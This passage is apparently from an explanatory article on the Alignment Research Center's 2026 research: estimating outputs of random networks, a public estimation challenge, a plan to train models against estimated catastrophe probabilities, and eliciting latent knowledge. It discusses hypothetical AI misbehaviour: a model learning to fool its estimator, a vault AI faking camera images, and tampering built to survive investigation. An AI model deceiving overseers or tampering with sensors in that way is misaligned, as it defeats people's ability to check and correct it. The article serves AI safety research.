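ARC started with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The task is to estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights, over inputs that follow a bell curve.

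The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 method of carrying averages, covariances and correlations among larger groups of neurons from one layer to the next. Its squared error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer and *K* is the size of the largest group of neurons whose correlations it tracks.

For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², provided that ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the advantage depended heavily on depth:

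| Hidden layers | Best mechanistic methods compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once they track groups of four |

The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. The researchers had four-layer networks output 1 only when a final value exceeded 3, and grouped the networks by how rarely this happened. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. A set of 5,695 samples would contain such an event only about 1% of the time, and sampling would need more than six million runs to be as accurate. The method beat every alternative the researchers tried until the event was nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/5,695.

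The new goal also seems to have improved the method. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the attempt to beat sampling with the discovery of two technical changes, which deal with correlations that count the same neuron more than once. When the researchers removed these changes, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. This is better evidence of progress than ARC could offer when it was looking for an estimator with a list of attractive properties.

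The comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized them for hardware. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate one 16 neurons wide, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to the public. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd ranks programs by squared error, with a bonus for using less of the budget. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible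 algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and offered $50,000 in prizes. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs and reached a squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary random sampling. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* describes a method that uses no sampling, whose error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ was more than 20 times that of ordinary sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that a team's analytic estimator lost even to simple sampling, and that the improved sampler that replaced it scored 23 times better.

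Depth probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for *L* layers of width *n*, their algorithm's squared error is at most

*c* × (*L*/*n*)^*K*,

where *c* depends only on *K*. In Phase 1, *L*/*n* was 32/256, or 1/8. In the four-layer networks on which ARC's methods did well, it was 1/64. With *K* = 3, that difference alone makes the bound 8³ = 512 times larger. For Phase 2, the organizers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which brings the ratio back to 1/64, in order to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

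Phase 2 offered another $100,000 and closed on 17 October 2026. Its final ranking does not appear to be public yet. A win for mechanistic methods would support ARC's approach for wide networks, but it wouldn't overturn the Phase 1 result, since nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when networks are very deep. Phase 1 suggests that good estimators are hard to find even for networks with no learned structure. It doesn't refute the principle, because the principle concerns the best possible estimator and contestants had about six weeks to find one.

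### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve, so the algorithm can ignore most correlations among large groups of neurons. Training can make a few of those correlations very important. The algorithm would then need advice about which ones to track, and ARC does not yet know how to produce that advice. In 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights had been trained.

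In a reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said it could not yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models, which are tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. The random networks in Phase 2 of the challenge have 16.8 million parameters, about 12,000 times as many as the largest AlgZoo model, so the difficulty comes much more from what training adds than from size.

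### ARC's pipeline in 2026

ARC researcher Mike Winer set out the current plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), speaking for himself and not for the whole organization. It has four steps:

1. Watch the model train and detect structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
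4. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

If this worked, developers would not need an example of the model behaving catastrophically. ARC wants to watch training because its work on backdoors showed that obfuscation can hide structure in a finished network.

Winer describes ARC's ideas about the first two steps as half-baked. ARC has not fully understood even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and he says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". His best guess is that the advice should be a compressed description of how the network came about. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. That description is very short but takes a long time to run, so the advice might also need longer programs that run faster.

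The third step has to deal with real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people want help with homework. Winer accepts sampling here because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, but it hasn't shaped the outside world that way. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average, and developers want to know how often an input lies more than two standard deviations above zero. If the true average is zero, the answer is 2.3%. Counting such cases among 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.5 percentage points. Using the same inputs to estimate the average, then calculating the frequency from it, reduces the error to about 0.2 points. ARC has spent little time on more realistic cases.

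Training a model to lower an estimate might only teach it to fool the estimator. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanation. ARC replied that an ordinary loss is the same for two models that behave identically in training, whereas a mechanistic loss can depend on how each model reaches its answers and what it would do outside training. This is an advantage if the estimates stay accurate while the model is trained to lower them, but ARC can't test that until it has estimates for trained networks.

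### What would still produce honest reports?

The pipeline returns numbers instead of answers in ordinary language. The vault's owner could learn the probability of a precisely defined event, but could not simply ask whether the diamond is safe.

A probability might be enough for some purposes. In replies below *Returning to ARC*, ARC gives the example of a chess program that sometimes stops trying to win. The estimator would never report that the program isn't trying, but it would lower its estimate of the program's chance of winning. Someone worried about a takeover could similarly ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. This probability should rise if the vault AI has faked the camera's picture but a person opening the vault would see an empty pedestal.

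It would not rise if the tampering could survive the investigation. One could ask instead what people would find if they first shut down every AI and then investigated at the most damaging moment. ARC thinks good answers to such questions would provide most of what it wants, but that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. Even then, it calls the approach "far from bulletproof". So the worst case in the original problem, where tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find, remains unsolved.

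Winer's account of advice comes closer to eliciting latent knowledge. Whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should incorporate it. He imagines an AI discovering chemicals that make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model has learned about the damage but people haven't, the estimate of catastrophe should include it. Some people have asked him whether this amounts to training a second, inherently honest model, which he considers "very loosely correct". The method would extract the model's knowledge, though in a form that only another algorithm could use.

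Mechanistic anomaly detection would address sensor tampering more directly. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman proposes building a catastrophe detector that the model could fool only deliberately, then flagging cases where the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. Training would penalize both catastrophes and flagged cases. But by June 2026, this had become optional in the plan. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he could not begin to describe how it would work, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

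ARC has thus postponed the part of its work that most resembles ELK. It hopes eventually to define the presence of a diamond as whatever property causes certain regularities in what people observe. In its replies, ARC calls its reasons for expecting this to work "far from a complete story". Even if ARC manages to explain trained networks, that would not show that such a definition is possible.

### What ARC says about its chances

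Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. When Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, he called ARC's approach the most promising single backup if more conventional methods fail. He put the chance that those methods would fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

He gives ARC a roughly 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI overtakes its researchers. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models that learned from real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling.

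Christiano divides the uncertainty into two questions: whether every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and whether finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, to which he gives less than even odds. If these chances were 90% and 40%, the chance of both would be 36%. A 10% forecast would then imply that, even if both were true, ARC had only a little better than a one-in-four chance of finishing the work in time. The deadline may therefore account for much of the low figure, which makes the forecast a poor guide to whether the problem is solvable at all.

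The expected benefit is smaller still. Christiano estimates that ARC's work, including its less direct benefits, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that is enough to justify the effort, partly because ARC now makes claims that can be shown to be false. If ARC is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

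He was also cautious about other approaches. In the introduction to the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That judgement covers much more than ELK.

None of these figures is a probability that ELK is solvable. ARC could reach its goals and still be unable to tell a real diamond from undetectable tampering, or miss them even though a different solution exists. Christiano and Xu gave odds on the worst-case problem itself in 2021 and 2022, and no one appears to have published a newer figure.
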